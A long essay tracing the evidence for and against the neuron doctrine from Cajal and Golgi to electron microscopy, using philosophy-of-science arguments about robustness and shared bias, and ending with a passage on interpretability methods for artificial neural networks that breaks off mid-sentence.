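Golgi also refused to apply Apáthy's results to vertebrates, and he was consistent in this. Supporters of the neuron doctrine could not so easily do the same, because Waldeyer's review had relied partly on crustaceans and worms, and Ramón y Cajal called Gustaf Retzius's observations on invertebrates "very important". If they accepted free endings in such animals as evidence, they could not dismiss Apáthy's continuous threads merely because the threads came from worms. They had to find a fault in his method or in the theory that only fibrils conduct.

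### A reflex without cell bodies

Bethe's experiment on the shore crab, which Loeb (1900) quotes in Bethe's own words in *Comparative Physiology of the Brain*, challenged the idea that the cell body is the centre of a neuron's activity. In most of the crab's nerve cells, a single process leaves the cell body and runs a long way before giving off its first dendrites and the fibre to the muscle. Bethe thought it strange that an impulse arriving at the dendrites would travel to the cell body and back when it could cross directly to the motor fibre.

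The crab's anatomy allowed him to test this, because he could cut away the cell bodies but leave the neuropile, the tangle of fine fibres and dendrites where incoming impulses reach the motor cells. If impulses had to pass through the cell bodies, removing those bodies should paralyse the muscles at once.

Bethe chose the cells that move the second antenna. Cutting the nerve to the antenna paralysed it completely, so no other nerve could produce the reflex. But when he removed only the cell bodies, the antenna stayed stiff and in its normal position. It still drew back when he stimulated it, then stretched out again.

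Loeb called Bethe's operation difficult and noted that it had succeeded in only two cases. Two cases are enough to show that a reflex can occur without the cell bodies, provided that Bethe removed all of them, since a few remaining cells could have kept the antenna working. But the reflexes weakened over the following days and then disappeared, which would be surprising if some cells had survived to maintain their fibres.

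The result refutes the view that every impulse must pass through the cell body, which Cajal gave up in the same year for other reasons. It also contradicts Hoche's version of the neuron doctrine, in which every part of the neuron is necessary for normal excitation. But it does not refute the view that nerve cells are separate. Waller had found that severed fibres in the frog look normal for two or three days before they break down. If the crab's motor fibres are parts of cells, they too should work for a while without their cell bodies and then fail, as they did. Bethe had left the junctions in the neuropile intact, so his experiment could not show whether the fibres there touch or fuse.

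Bethe drew a broader conclusion. Golgi quotes him as dismissing the idea that cells are centres of nervous activity as "only a morphological speculation". Bethe's view suited Golgi, but he said there were too few data to dwell on it. Loeb thought the result of little importance even if correct, because he regarded the reflex arc as simply a fast conductor whose exact route through the cell hardly mattered.

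### A boundary that disappears

Held examined places where the end of an axon touches the body of another nerve cell. In embryos and very young animals, he could always see a line between the two cells, because the boundary bent light more strongly than the substance on either side. In adults he could not find this line, and he concluded that the cells had fused.

Even so, *Progress in Medicine* counted Held's findings in favour of the neuron doctrine. That was reasonable for young tissue, where Held had seen a boundary that others had only inferred. But his conclusion about adult tissue was evidence against the doctrine for anyone who thought contact was essential to it.

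The disappearance of the line in adult tissue is weaker evidence for fusion than Held supposed. The line would vanish if the cells fused, but also if the substance on either side came to bend light as strongly as the boundary did. No light microscope could resolve the gap between adult nerve cells, so separate cells could easily look continuous. The line in young tissue is harder to explain if the cells were already fused. Held's observations therefore support separate cells early in life but don't show whether the cells later fuse.

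### Nissl's central grey

Franz Nissl attacked the neuron doctrine in a 1903 book, but his own stain had provided some of the best evidence that an injured nerve cell reacts as a unit. Supporters of the doctrine could keep using that evidence without accepting his conclusions.

Nissl based his opposition to the neuron doctrine on the *Centralgrau*, or central grey. According to Golgi, Nissl defined it as everything between the nerve cells and the point where the fibres lose their myelin. This was a good place to challenge the doctrine, because neither Marchi's stain nor the older dyes could follow single fibres there.

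But Nissl's definition located the central grey without describing its structure, so it gave no reason to expect either contact or fusion. He also rejected what Golgi's stain had shown of the side branches of axons, and so discarded one of the few methods that could trace single fibres in this region. Although Nissl was a potential ally, Golgi complained that he had denied the existence of a nerve network before he was in a position to check, and called his ideas speculation.

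### Cajal's answer with reduced silver

Cajal answered Apáthy and Bethe with his reduced silver nitrate method, which stains neurofibrils more reliably than theirs. He used it on motor nerve endings in muscle, on mossy fibres in the cerebellum and on the small swellings where axons touch the motor cells of the spinal cord. In all three, the neurofibrils formed loops, rings or small nets inside the ending, and he did not see them continue into the next cell.

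In the article translated by Partsalis and colleagues, Cajal pointed out that if only the fibrils conducted, an impulse arriving at a muscle would go round the loop and return to its own nerve cell without making the muscle contract. The argument is strong against Apáthy and Bethe's theory but much weaker against continuity in general, because the stain leaves the clear substance around the fibrils uncoloured, and two cells could share that substance even if their fibrils didn't meet.

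Cajal also disputed that the fibrils were separate conductors. With his stain and Arturo Donaggio's, they appeared as a connected mesh inside the cell body. He argued that Bethe's method had coloured only the thick filaments and missed the finer ones between them. Golgi, however, quoted Jäderholm, who thought such meshes were artefacts that could form when fibrils clumped together during preparation, or when cell fluid clotted into a net and took up the stain. Jäderholm considered such artefacts most common with Donaggio's method, much rarer with Cajal's and very rare with Bethe's.

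The pictures alone could not show whether Bethe's stain had missed part of the mesh or the other stains had created it. Cajal had better evidence from comparisons made with a single stain. In hibernating lizards, the fibrils of the large motor cells had merged into thick cords, unlike those in lizards kept at 30 °C for several hours. Fibrils also changed in a young rabbit kept at 10 °C for six hours. An artefact that affected every preparation equally would not explain these differences, and threads that merge in the cold are unlikely to be permanently insulated conductors.

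Bethe also proposed that a fine net on the surface of nerve cells was the missing connection, joining the incoming nerve endings to the fibrils inside. He let Cajal examine his original slides, and Cajal found that the stain had not coloured the nerve endings, so Bethe had mistaken the net for them. A better lens showed that the net and the fibrils inside the cell only overlapped in the image. Golgi, after whom Bethe had named the net, also denied that it was related to the nerve network he himself had described. Golgi had good reason to want another network in the grey matter, which makes his agreement with Cajal on this point more convincing.

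In his Nobel lecture, Ramón y Cajal said he had searched more widely for joins between nerve cells, using his own stain and those of Bethe, Luis Simarro, Donaggio and Max Bielschowsky, and had never found one as clear as the free endings. This was a demanding standard, because a very fine bridge would be harder to see than a swollen tip. He added that any real joins would be accidents or deformities of almost no importance, which allowed him to discount a genuine exception in advance.

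The five stains were also not fully independent. Investigators used all of them to show neurofibrils, so all of them might have missed a bridge that contained no fibrils. Reduced silver also shows only those nerve endings that contain a ring of filaments, which nobody knew until electron microscopists discovered it. Many endings in the spinal cord lack this ring, and the method shows almost no endings in the cerebral cortex. Held and Leopold Auerbach had drawn motor cells thickly covered with nerve endings. Some supporters of the neuron doctrine dismissed the covering as an artefact, but electron micrographs from the 1950s showed that it was real.

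Cajal allowed that his methods might have missed something. He said in Stockholm that future workers might discover "some coloration process capable of revealing new and more intimate connexions". He imagined hidden threads linking nerve cells as creepers link the trees of a tropical forest. In 1907 he wrote that his books would lose only a couple of paragraphs to such a discovery, because his descriptions of cells and pathways would still be correct. He was right about most of his anatomy, but those paragraphs would have included the claim that nerve cells meet only by contact.

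### Golgi's verdict in 1906

Golgi thought highly of the new stains for the inside of nerve cells and called Cajal's results the finest of all. But different stains gave conflicting results. Golgi compared them to roads that converge on the same goal but "have not yet met", and concluded that nobody could yet use the results for or against the neuron theory, even those that would have supported his own view.

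The comparison referred to studies of the inside of the cell. Golgi was harsher about the whole doctrine, saying that none of Waldeyer's arguments for it would stand examination and that the anatomical arguments were too weak "either individually or as a whole".

Golgi also argued from the functions of different parts of the brain. He conceded that if each function had a sharply bounded area of its own, this would indirectly support independent neurons. But experiments had shown that the boundaries were vague and that one area could partly take over from another. Golgi explained this by the side branches of axons, through which a single fibre might reach an enormous number of cells in distant centres. This is a good argument against a strict division of labour between cells, but it doesn't support fusion, because an axon can also touch many separate cells, as Cajal thought a granule cell's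 axon does in the cerebellum.

Golgi was partly right that the neuron doctrine was in decline. Cajal admitted that until 1903 most published work on how nerve fibres form had favoured the chain theory. But by July 1907 Anton Dohrn had abandoned that theory and Bethe had made concessions.

### Reasons for discounting evidence

The different methods consistently pointed to separate cells only when supporters of the neuron doctrine set some results aside. Their reasons for doing so were good in some cases and poor in others.

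Ramón y Cajal said that his opponents relied on "incomplete methods" that showed less than his own. He had demonstrated this in the dispute over regenerating nerves, and he had also checked Bethe's surface net on Bethe's own slides. He had much less evidence against Held. He called the fusions that Held and others reported "accidental images" and named van Gehuchten and three other investigators who agreed, but this was a judgement about unclear pictures. *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience* credits Cajal with demonstrating that the evidence for a network reflected staining artefacts, which is fair for Bethe's net but too generous for Held's fusions.

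In 1907 Cajal also blamed the opposition on young investigators' hunger for reputation, which had no bearing on whether their observations were correct. His complaint that his opponents had six or eight contradictory theories was stronger. They could have been right that nerve cells join even if they were wrong about where, but their disagreements meant that their observations did not support one another. Nissl denied Golgi's network, Golgi would not extend Apáthy's findings to vertebrates, and Held gave up Bethe's surface net and looked for fusion at the nerve endings. The evidence from embryos, injured nerves and stained tissue, by contrast, agreed on which fibre belonged to which cell body.

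That agreement did not extend to the junction between cells, where Held's observations remained a problem. Cajal predicted in 1907 that Held's theory would replace that of Apáthy and Bethe. Partsalis and colleagues write that Cajal's long reply to Apáthy in 1908 effectively ended the renewed campaign against the neuron doctrine. But Held still defended continuity in the early 1930s, as did the Dutch anatomist Jan Boeke and the German anatomist Philipp Stöhr, who worked largely on nerve endings outside the brain.

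Cajal published his last defence of the neuron doctrine, *¿Neuronismo o reticularismo?* (Ramón y Cajal, 1933), the year before he died. Its 144 pages set out what the subtitle calls the objective proofs that nerve cells are anatomical units. DeFelipe singles it out among the works in which Cajal summarised his contributions to the doctrine. The proofs still came from light microscopy, which could neither confirm nor rule out the fusions that Held described.

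## How much the agreement proved

No method available before the 1950s could show on its own that nerve cells only touch, so the neuron doctrine relied on agreement among several methods. Verworn and Barker treated that agreement as an argument in itself, but Golgi judged each claim by its own evidence and was not persuaded. Philosophers of science have since worked out when agreement adds support and when it adds almost nothing.

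### Why agreement counts

In 1840 the English philosopher William Whewell gave the idea its best-known name, the "consilience of inductions". He meant that a hypothesis designed for one class of facts sometimes turns out to explain a quite different class. Newton's theory of gravitation, for example, explained how the planets disturb one another's orbits, and then also accounted for the precession of the equinoxes, a slow shift in the direction of the earth's axis. Whewell thought a false hypothesis could be adjusted to fit one class of facts but would not then fit another by luck. He knew of no case in which consilience had supported a hypothesis that later proved false. General relativity has since replaced Newton's theory, his leading example, though Newton's remains an excellent approximation.

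Coko reports that nineteenth-century scientists and philosophers regarded consilience, or support from different kinds of facts, as the highest test of a hypothesis. Verworn was therefore using a familiar kind of argument in 1900.

Whewell also held that a true theory can explain new facts with few additions, while a false one needs a new assumption each time. Chemists who believed that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston had to suppose, once they began to weigh things, that phlogiston makes bodies lighter. The network theory did badly on this test. Its defenders had to assume that growing fibres later fuse with the cells they reach, that the joins carry impulses but not nourishment, and that parts of the network conduct in only one direction. One of these assumptions later turned out to describe something real, though.

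Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result "robust" if several independent methods lead to it, and explains the advantage with arithmetic. A chain of reasoning is sound only if every step holds. If each of four steps has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, the chain is sound only 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent, of the time. But a conclusion reached by several separate methods loses its support only if all of them fail. If each of *m* methods misleads with probability *p*, and their failures are independent, the probability that all of them mislead is *pᵐ*. For four methods at 30 per cent, that is less than 1 per cent.

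### A worked example

Suppose an anatomist in the mid-1880s, when most anatomists believed in a network, puts the odds that nerve cells are discrete at 1 to 4. Four methods are available, and each gives evidence of discreteness with probability 0.9 if the cells are discrete and 0.3 if they are continuous. These numbers are invented, since nobody measured such error rates.

The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable a result is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. For one method it is 0.9 / 0.3, or 3. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, explain that the ratios of several methods can be multiplied together if the results are independent given each hypothesis. In other words, if we already knew whether the cells were discrete, one method's result would tell us nothing more about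 another's. If all four methods report discreteness, the calculation is then:

- Probability if the cells are discrete: 0.9⁴ = 0.6561
- Probability if they are continuous: 0.3⁴ = 0.0081
- Joint likelihood ratio: 0.6561 / 0.0081 = 81
- New odds: 81 × 1/4, or about 20 to 1

The anatomist should now be about 95 per cent confident that the cells are discrete.

The methods could also share a bias that, if the cells are continuous, has a 20 per cent chance of making all four indicate discreteness. If each method's overall error rate is still 0.3, it must indicate discreteness with probability 0.125 when the bias is absent (because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3).

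- Probability if the cells are discrete: 0.6561, as before
- Probability if they are continuous: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125⁴ ≈ 0.2002
- Joint likelihood ratio: 0.6561 / 0.2002 ≈ 3.3
- New odds: 3.3 × 1/4, or about 0.8 to 1

Four agreeing methods are now worth barely more than one. Nobody could discover this by testing the methods one at a time, because each is exactly as reliable as before. Much smaller biases also do damage:

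| Chance of a shared bias if cells are continuous | Joint likelihood ratio | New odds | Confidence that cells are discrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 1% | 38 | 9.5 to 1 | 90% |
| 5% | 12 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 20% | 3.3 | 0.8 to 1 | 45% |

Adding more methods with the same weakness does not overcome it. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a shared bias would make every method point to discrete neurons, their agreement can be at most 5 times as likely if neurons are discrete as if they are not, however many methods agree and however accurate they are otherwise.

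### Agreement on a wrong answer

Wimsatt gives a real case from evolutionary biology. Nearly all of the many mathematical models of group selection, in which natural selection acts on whole groups of organisms, implied that it rarely matters. But when Michael Wade tested this on flour beetles, group selection overpowered selection among individuals. Wade then re-examined twelve of the models and found five unrealistic assumptions, each of which worked against group selection. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. The modellers included both supporters and sceptics of group selection, so a shared wish for one answer does not explain the shared assumptions.

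Stegenga and Menon describe a similar failure in microscopy. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it with electron and light microscopes and after several chemical treatments, and one claimed to see it in living bacteria. Most scientists now think mesosomes are artefacts. The apparently varied evidence had relied on a shared technique for preparing the samples.

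Even methods that have nothing in common can fail to reinforce each other. Stegenga and Menon imagine a murder in which half the suspects come from La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60 per cent are blond and 60 per cent have type A blood, against 40 per cent for each among the others. Each clue on its own makes it more likely that the murderer came from La Jolla. But only 20 per cent of the La Jolla suspects have both features, against 40 per cent of the others, so the two clues together make it less likely. Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived, but it shows that using different instruments does not guarantee the kind of independence that the multiplication requires.

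### Ruling out one rival at a time

Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that many convincing cases in science do not depend on methods that have as little as possible in common, even though such methods seem a sensible guard against shared error. In 1827, for example, the botanist Robert Brown saw particles from pollen moving in water. He saw the same motion with pollen from other plants, so the peculiar form of the first plant's pollen could not explain it. He then saw it with powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, which ruled out a vital force. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting.

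Many of these experiments were almost identical, and they were far from independent, since a fault in the way Brown suspended his particles would have affected them all. Yet the French physicist Jean Perrin could use them as evidence that the liquid itself is in constant invisible motion, because each one ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not. On Schupbach's account, a new method adds support if the favoured hypothesis would explain its result well and a remaining rival would better explain the opposite result.

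Several of the best findings about nerve cells fit this description:

- The free endings in Cajal's baskets might have been an artefact of silver. Methylene blue, which works by different chemistry, showed the same endings.
- They might have been fibres that were still growing. Cajal had also found them in adult birds.
- Fibres might need living bridges to grow along. Harrison's grew into clotted lymph, where there were none.
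- The outer stump of a cut nerve might rebuild its own fibres. Cajal and Marinescu found the detours by which new fibres had reached it.

This evidence could not rule out that nerve cells were joined by bridges too fine to see under a light microscope and too narrow to let nourishment through. If such bridges existed, stained endings, growing fibres and degeneration would look the same as if the cells only touched. Cajal searched for joins with five neurofibril stains, which made it less plausible that a fault in any one stain had hidden them, but did not rule out bridges that none of the stains could show.

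In the example with a 20 per cent shared bias, agreement from a fifth method that is free of the bias triples the ratio, from 3.3 to 9.8, while agreement from one that shares the bias lowers it slightly, to about 3. The ratio falls in the second case because sound methods should err occasionally, so a long run of perfect agreement begins to suggest the bias.

Stegenga and Menon accept much of Schupbach's criticism of independence but still defend independence as a sufficient condition. If two results each support a hypothesis, and are independent of each other given the hypothesis and given its denial, then together they must support it more than either does alone. Stegenga and Menon add that researchers can seldom be sure that the condition holds.

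### When results conflict

Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, had earlier raised a more basic objection, that different methods usually disagree. He argues that science looks more harmonious than it is because historians tend to write about its successes. With influenza, for example, doctors' experience with patients suggested that it spreads only through close contact, while mathematical models, some experiments and an outbreak on a grounded aeroplane suggested that it can also travel through the air. Scientists had no agreed way to weigh these results against each other. In such cases, he argues, an appeal to varied evidence is "worse than useless", because the variety caused the problem.

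He also doubts that researchers can easily tell whether methods are independent. For instance, they often calibrate a new technique against an old one, so some of the later agreement comes from the calibration.

Both objections apply to the neuron doctrine. Around 1900 its supporters faced Apáthy's reports of continuous fibrils, Held's reports of vanishing cell boundaries, and reports that severed nerves could rebuild themselves. Cajal dismissed his opponents' methods as incomplete because they showed less than his own. To the extent that he judged a stain by whether it revealed free endings, its agreement with his earlier results was not new evidence.

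In the worked example, a single conflicting result can change the odds considerably. If errors are independent, a report of continuity has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.7, or 1/7. Three reports of discreteness and one of continuity then have a combined likelihood ratio of 27/7, or about 3.9, which makes the odds almost even. An anatomist who ignores the conflicting report gets odds of nearly 7 to 1, so it matters a great deal whether there is a good reason to ignore it.

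Lehtinen, a philosopher at the University of Helsinki, replied that anyone who gathers evidence for a hypothesis has already judged which pieces are relevant, and so knows something about how they compare. This is a fair answer when the researcher can check the rejected evidence, as Cajal did when he examined Bethe's slides and found that the stain had missed the nerve endings. It is a weaker answer in Held's case, because Cajal could offer only a different reading of unclear images.

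*Robust and Discordant Evidence*, which draws on clinical research, defends agreement as a goal of inquiry even when current results conflict. The dispute over cut nerves is an example from the history of the neuron. Reports of self-regeneration led Cajal and Marinescu to search tissue that earlier investigators thought had no fibres, and the fibres they found there were better evidence than another case of ordinary regrowth would have been.

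Disagreement can also be evidence that methods do not share a bias. In the example with a 20 per cent bias, the bias always makes all four methods agree. If one of them reports continuity, the bias must be absent, and the likelihood ratio for the four results is about 53, compared with 3.3 for unanimous agreement. Real biases are rarely all-or-nothing, but the same reasoning explains why an earlier disagreement between the Golgi stain and methylene blue over dendritic spines helped Cajal's case.

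### The evidence for each claim

The ratings in the table are judgements of how well each line of evidence supported the neuron doctrine's four claims before the electron microscope: that a nerve fibre and its cell body are one cell (claim 1), that this cell comes from one embryonic cell (claim 2), that it lives and dies as a unit (claim 3), and that it meets other cells only by contact (claim 4). A dash means little or no support.

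| Line of evidence | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Claim 4 | What it shared or borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golgi-stained tissue | Strong | – | – | Moderate | One silver stain in many laboratories; mostly young tissue |
| Methylene blue | Moderate | – | – | Moderate | Different chemistry, but the same limit on what a light microscope can resolve |
| Neurofibril stains | Moderate | – | – | Weak | Several stains that all colour the same threads |
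| Sections of embryos | Moderate | Moderate | – | – | Young tissue; the Golgi stain for Cajal's growth cones |
| Harrison's operations and cultures | Strong | Strong | – | – | Young tissue, but no silver stain in the living cultures |
| Degeneration after injury | Strong | – | Strong | Weak | Separate method; Forel took the absence of fusion from the Golgi stain |
| Direction of conduction | – | – | – | – | Largely derived from stained tissue |
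| Reflexes | – | – | – | Weak | Sherrington took the boundary from stained tissue and degeneration |
| Recordings inside motor cells, 1951 | – | – | – | Moderate | Separate method, but only one kind of cell |

Claim 1 had the best support. Anatomists could follow a silver-stained fibre back to its cell body, Harrison watched an isolated cell put out a process, and cutting a fibre caused a reaction in the cell body. It is hard to think of one error that would produce all three results if fibre and cell body were separate. All three depended on light microscopes, but this did little to weaken the argument. Stegenga and Menon point out that a shared assumption is a threat only if it might be wrong, and they give wave optics as an example of a theory secure enough for different lines of evidence to share. Harrison's fibres were thick enough to see clearly with a light microscope.

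Claim 2 depended on fewer experiments. They all used embryos, which is not a weakness for a claim about where cells come from. His's sections, Harrison's operations and the cultures had different faults. For example, His's sections came from dead embryos and could not show movement, but a living culture could.

Degeneration provided most of the support for claim 3, but in several forms. Waller followed the breakdown of the severed fibre, while Gudden and Nissl studied the damaged cell body with different techniques. Bethe, an opponent of the doctrine, unintentionally added support when his crabs' reflexes failed some days after he removed the cell bodies.

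Claim 4 had as many lines of evidence as claim 1, but they were much less independent. The stains in the first three rows could all miss a very fine bridge. Many of the free endings were seen in embryos or newborn animals, so the results could not exclude Held's view that cells fuse as they mature. Forel and Gowers, who wrote about injury and disease, relied on the Golgi stain for the claim that cells are separate, and Sherrington's physiology also relied partly on stained tissue. Their work therefore did not add three independent lines of evidence for contact.

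*Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience* quotes Cajal's claim that the precise localisation of degeneration would be impossible to explain if neurons were not completely independent. This goes too far, because degeneration would also stop at a join that carried impulses but not nourishment. According to the same article, both sides used the Golgi stain to support their views, so how the stain was interpreted on this question depended heavily on the observer.

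The evidence against the cruder alternatives to claim 4 was better. If thick joins like those in Dogiel's drawing of the retina had been common, Nansen, Cajal, Kölliker and Retzius should have found them. By about 1900 an anatomist could reasonably be confident of claims 1 to 3 and that the cells did not form a network with visible joins. It was also reasonable to think the cells were completely separate, since this was the simpler view, but nobody had proved it. Sherrington's conditional wording in 1906, "if there be not actual confluence", was about right.

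### What electron microscopes showed

Electrons in a microscope have a far shorter wavelength than visible light, so an electron microscope can separate structures only a few nanometres apart. *Towards a Comprehensive Optical Connectome at Single Synapse Resolution via Expansion Microscopy* credits the first high-resolution images of nerve endings, published in the mid-1950s, to David Robertson, to Eduardo De Robertis and Stanley Bennett, and to Sanford Palay and George Palade. Robertson studied invertebrates, and De Robertis and Bennett studied the frog and the earthworm. Palay and Palade examined nerve cells from ganglia, the brainstem and the cerebellum, where Cajal had first described free endings.

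The images showed a membrane around each cell and a gap between the two cells. Palay put the gap's width at about 20 nm, which agrees with later measurements. On the sending side, Palay found mitochondria and many vesicles, tiny sacs that later work showed contain the chemical transmitter.

At about the same time, biologists were also reporting mesosomes in electron micrographs of bacteria. New methods of preserving bacteria later helped persuade most scientists that mesosomes were artefacts, so a sharp image did not guarantee that a structure was real. The gap between nerve cells, however, still appears when researchers prepare the tissue differently, by freezing it.

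Images of the gap did not show what the junction does. According to *Fluorescent Molecules That Help Reveal Previously Unidentified Neural Connections*, Sarah Luse described synapses in detail with the electron microscope but still called the significance of these relationships "problematical".

The confirmation of claim 4 in the 1950s did not strengthen the earlier evidence for it. Stegenga and Menon discuss a similar case in genetics. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty argued that DNA carries inherited traits between certain bacteria. They had six kinds of evidence, including chemical analysis, enzymes, ultraviolet absorption and molecular weight. Critics objected that all six depended on the same purified extract, which could have contained up to 5 per cent undetected protein. Avery and his colleagues were right about DNA, but their six results did share this weak point.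 Golgi, similarly, was wrong about the network, but several of his objections to the evidence were sound.

### Junctions that pass current directly

From the late 1950s, physiologists found that some nerve cells signal to each other without a chemical transmitter. At these electrical synapses, current flows directly from one cell into the next through gap junctions. *The Gliocentric Brain* (Robertson, 2018), a polemic against the neuron doctrine, describes how six protein units in one cell's membrane line up with six in the other's to form a channel between the two interiors. Robertson considers gap junctions more compatible with the reticular theory, because the cells' contents are continuous through these channels.

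Electrical synapses are exceptions to claim 4, and many also conduct in both directions, which breaks the law of dynamic polarization. But each cell keeps its own membrane, and the channels join particular cells rather than all the grey matter, so these synapses do not restore either of the old networks. In the article's examples, they connect the dendrites of neighbouring inhibitory cells. This arrangement is closer to Gerlach's network of dendrites, which Golgi rejected, than to Golgi's network of axon branches.

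Gap junctions also resemble the join that defenders of the network had to imagine to explain degeneration. They let through ions and other small molecules, including nutrients such as glucose, up to a molecular weight of about 1,000. Most proteins are far too large to pass, and a severed fibre cannot survive long without proteins from its own cell body. Two cells joined this way would therefore have looked separate in the older tests. Cutting the axon of one would not have made the other break down, and no light microscope could have shown the channels between them.

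## Methods for studying network internals and the errors they share

Cajal could not see the gap between two nerve cells, but researchers can read everything inside an artificial neural network. Such a network is a long calculation that passes numbers through layers of simple units, also called neurons. Training sets the weights, which determine how strongly one unit affects another. A unit's activation is its value on a particular input. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight and activation. In their view, networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because researchers can't see inside them.

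A full record of a network's numbers does not show which parts of the calculation produce a behaviour or what each part contributes. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, write that there is "no precise notion of a valid interpretation". Interpretability researchers can agree on every number and still disagree about the mechanism, whereas the anatomists disagreed about what was in the tissue.

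Most of the work described here is about language models, which predict the next word of a text. Besides ordinary neurons, these models usually contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another.

### Probes

A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. It is usually linear, meaning it only takes a weighted sum of the activations. If it predicts the fact correctly on new inputs, the activations contain that information.

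A probe can also succeed by memorising words. *Geometrically Disentangling* describes a check in which researchers give words random labels and see whether the probe learns those too. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that when a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form the probe cannot recover.

A network may not use the information that a probe finds in it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small networks to close nested brackets in the right order. On harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of how many brackets were open had a correlation of 0.67 with the true number, but removing that signal did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the attention link to the bracket that had to be closed next cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points,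 while blocking a random link cut it by about 1. Further tests suggested that the signals the probes had found help direct this attention link, so calling them unused would be too strong.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count objects in pictures. Some activations in the middle layers affected the answer even though a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could easily read the count from some activations that had no effect on the answer.

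### Ablation and patching

To find out which activations a network uses, researchers change some of them and watch the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes three common replacements for an activation: zero, its average over many inputs, and its value on a different input. The first two are forms of ablation, and the third is usually called activation patching. In the paper's example, a network correctly classified a recording of rain. When the researchers copied in one module's activations from a recording of a vacuum cleaner, the output changed to "vacuum cleaner". Researchers repeat such tests to identify a circuit, a small set of components and connections that can perform the task.

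In ablation, researchers remove part of a network to see whether a behaviour survives. The logic is the same as in a lesion experiment, such as Bethe's removal of a crab's nerve cell bodies to test whether a reflex survived. Unlike Bethe, the researchers can restore the part and try again.

Both methods can mislead when something else takes over the lost function, as neighbouring nerves may have done in Schiff's patients. In language models, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found backup attention heads that can look irrelevant until researchers remove the primary ones.

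Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this apparent repair is already under way in the intact network. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each, one or two "core" neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. The contribution *E* of a later component to the correct verdict followed a straight line:

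*E* = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the core signal. It is 1 in the intact network, 0 when the signal favours neither answer, and −1 when the signal is reversed. "Own" is the part of the component's contribution that comes from other sources, and γ is the component's fixed link to the core. If γ is negative, the component always pushes against the core signal, so weakening that signal raises the component's contribution without starting any new process. Of 81 components, 68 had a reliable link to the core, and 52 of those links were negative. Setting a core neuron to zero does not generally make λ zero, so ordinary ablation removes a different amount of signal on each input.

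The choice of replacement value can reverse a conclusion. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while doing the same to random neurons changed almost nothing. Replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals also changed almost nothing, because the values hardly varied between questions. The model's preference for the right answer depended on the neurons being on, but there was no sign that they carried information about a particular city. From the first test alone, most researchers would have concluded that the neurons held the answer.

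Patching can also create an effect through a route that the network does not normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a case in which a patch changed the answer by activating a dormant pathway, so the experiment identified the wrong mechanism.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore look for features, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as directions in the space of activations. A direction is a fixed pattern across many neurons, and its strength can vary.

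A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a long list of such features and rebuilds each set of activations **x** from a few of them. In the version that Cirillo and colleagues describe, it computes

**h** = ReLU(W₁**x** + b₁) and **x̂** = W₂**h** + b₂

where **h** lists the strength of each feature, ReLU turns negative values into zero, and **x̂** is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖**h**‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises heavy use of features, with λ here setting the balance. Neither term measures what the original network does with **x** afterwards.

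The result also depends on chance. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same activations from GPT-2, an early language model, changing only the random starting point. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Many features appeared in nearly every run, but a smaller group almost never reappeared.

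The unstable features mattered less to the network's predictions, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. The region may therefore be real even if the individual features are arbitrary. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite evidence that autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can produce features with plausible explanations, so a plausible explanation does not prove that a feature is part of a learned mechanism.

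### Structure that forms during training

Some researchers study how a mechanism forms during training instead of starting from the finished network. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this approach to embryology. Wilhelm His had to infer growth from a series of different dead embryos, whereas researchers can save copies of one network throughout its training and compare them directly.

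They still have to examine each copy with probes, interventions or some other measurement, so their results are subject to the errors of those methods. Golgi warned that cells which begin separately need not stay separate, and a network's mechanisms can likewise change after they first appear. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model in which the smallest sufficient set of attention heads went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while the model's accuracy held steady.

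### Many explanations that pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's tests single out one explanation. If they do, the explanation is identifiable, a term borrowed from statistics. They used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. The first had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computed XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways, such as "either, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

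They searched in two ways:

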